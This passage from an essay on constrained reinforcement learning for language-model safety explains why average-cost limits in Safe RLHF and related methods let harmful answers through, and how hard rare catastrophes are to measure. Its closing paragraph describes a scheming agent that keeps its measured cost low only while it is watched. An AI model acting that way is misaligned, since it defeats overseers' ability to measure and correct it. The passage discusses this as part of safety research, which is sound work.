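The middle row of that table meets an average cost limit of zero, and half of its answers are harmful. In Safety Gym, costs were never negative, so a safe step couldn't cancel an unsafe one, although it could bring down an average. With learned costs, a very safe answer has a negative cost and directly offsets a harmful one. The share of harmful answers that a limit of zero permits depends on the scores:

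| Cost of a harmless answer | Cost of a harmful answer | Largest harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 50% |
| −5 | 10 | 33% |
| −1 | 9 | 10% |
| −1 | 99 | 1% |

Dai and colleagues introduced $d$ to control the probability of harmful answers, but an average alone doesn't determine that probability. A designer has to count the harmful answers separately, as Dai and colleagues did with crowdworkers.

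The limit would rule out even one catastrophic answer, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, only if the cost model gave that answer an extremely high cost. If harmless answers have a cost of −1, holding catastrophic ones to one in a million would require a cost of about a million. Training on comparisons doesn't push the cost model toward numbers that large, because a difference of 10 already means that more than 99.99% of people would call one answer worse. The costs reflect how reliably people agree about which answer is worse, and contain almost no information about how much worse it is.

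The designer could instead count only catastrophes, with a cost of 1 for each and a limit of one in a million answers. But at that rate only about one in 1,000 batches of 1,000 answers would contain a catastrophe, so the program would rarely raise the penalty. To be 95% confident that the final model met the limit, the designer would have to check about three million answers and find no catastrophes. If the cost model wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless answers, there would be about 10,000 false alarms for each real catastrophe at that rate. A service that gives 100 million answers a day could stay within the limit and still produce 100 catastrophic ones every day.

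Two newer methods, both by Chittepu and colleagues, replace the plain average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* describes HC-RLHF (2025) as requiring the model to be safe with high confidence. Such a requirement allows for sampling error. If 1,000 test answers have an average cost of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 2, the model appears to meet a limit of zero, but it would fail because the 95% upper bound on its average cost is slightly above zero.

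RAD (2026) compares whole distributions of cost. In the simplest rule of this type, the new model may not exceed any level of cost more often than a reference model does, so safe answers can't make up for additional terrible ones. But if the reference model gives a catastrophic answer once in a million times, the new model may do so too. Estimating that part of the distribution also still takes millions of answers.

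A limit on every answer, the strict requirement that Dai and colleagues gave up, is better suited to preventing catastrophes. The nearest practical equivalent is a safety filter that checks each prompt and answer, which they recommend in addition to training. But a filter, like the cost model, can fail to recognise a dangerous answer.

### Accidents and intentions

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on Safety Gym in the same newsletter as Flo, pointed out that an untrained policy contains no information about its constraints. The agent has to violate them to learn what they are, so this approach could never bring violations down to zero without another source of information, such as a human overseer or a shield. Later work is consistent with this, since DOPE needs a safe policy to start with.

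Safe RLHF learns about harm from answers that people label as harmful before the reinforcement learning begins. The model still produces harmful text while it trains, but that text does little damage if only researchers and crowdworkers read it. An agent that can run programs or use the internet could do damage during training, and Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world.

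Shah was also unsure how much this mattered for long-term safety. He worried less about a system that doesn't know what people want it to avoid than about one that has different goals and is "plotting against us". Constrained training addresses the first problem, because the agent learns what is off limits and has a reason to comply. An agent that is plotting already knows what is off limits. It could keep its measured cost low for as long as somebody was measuring, and the multiplier would fall just as it does for a safe agent.
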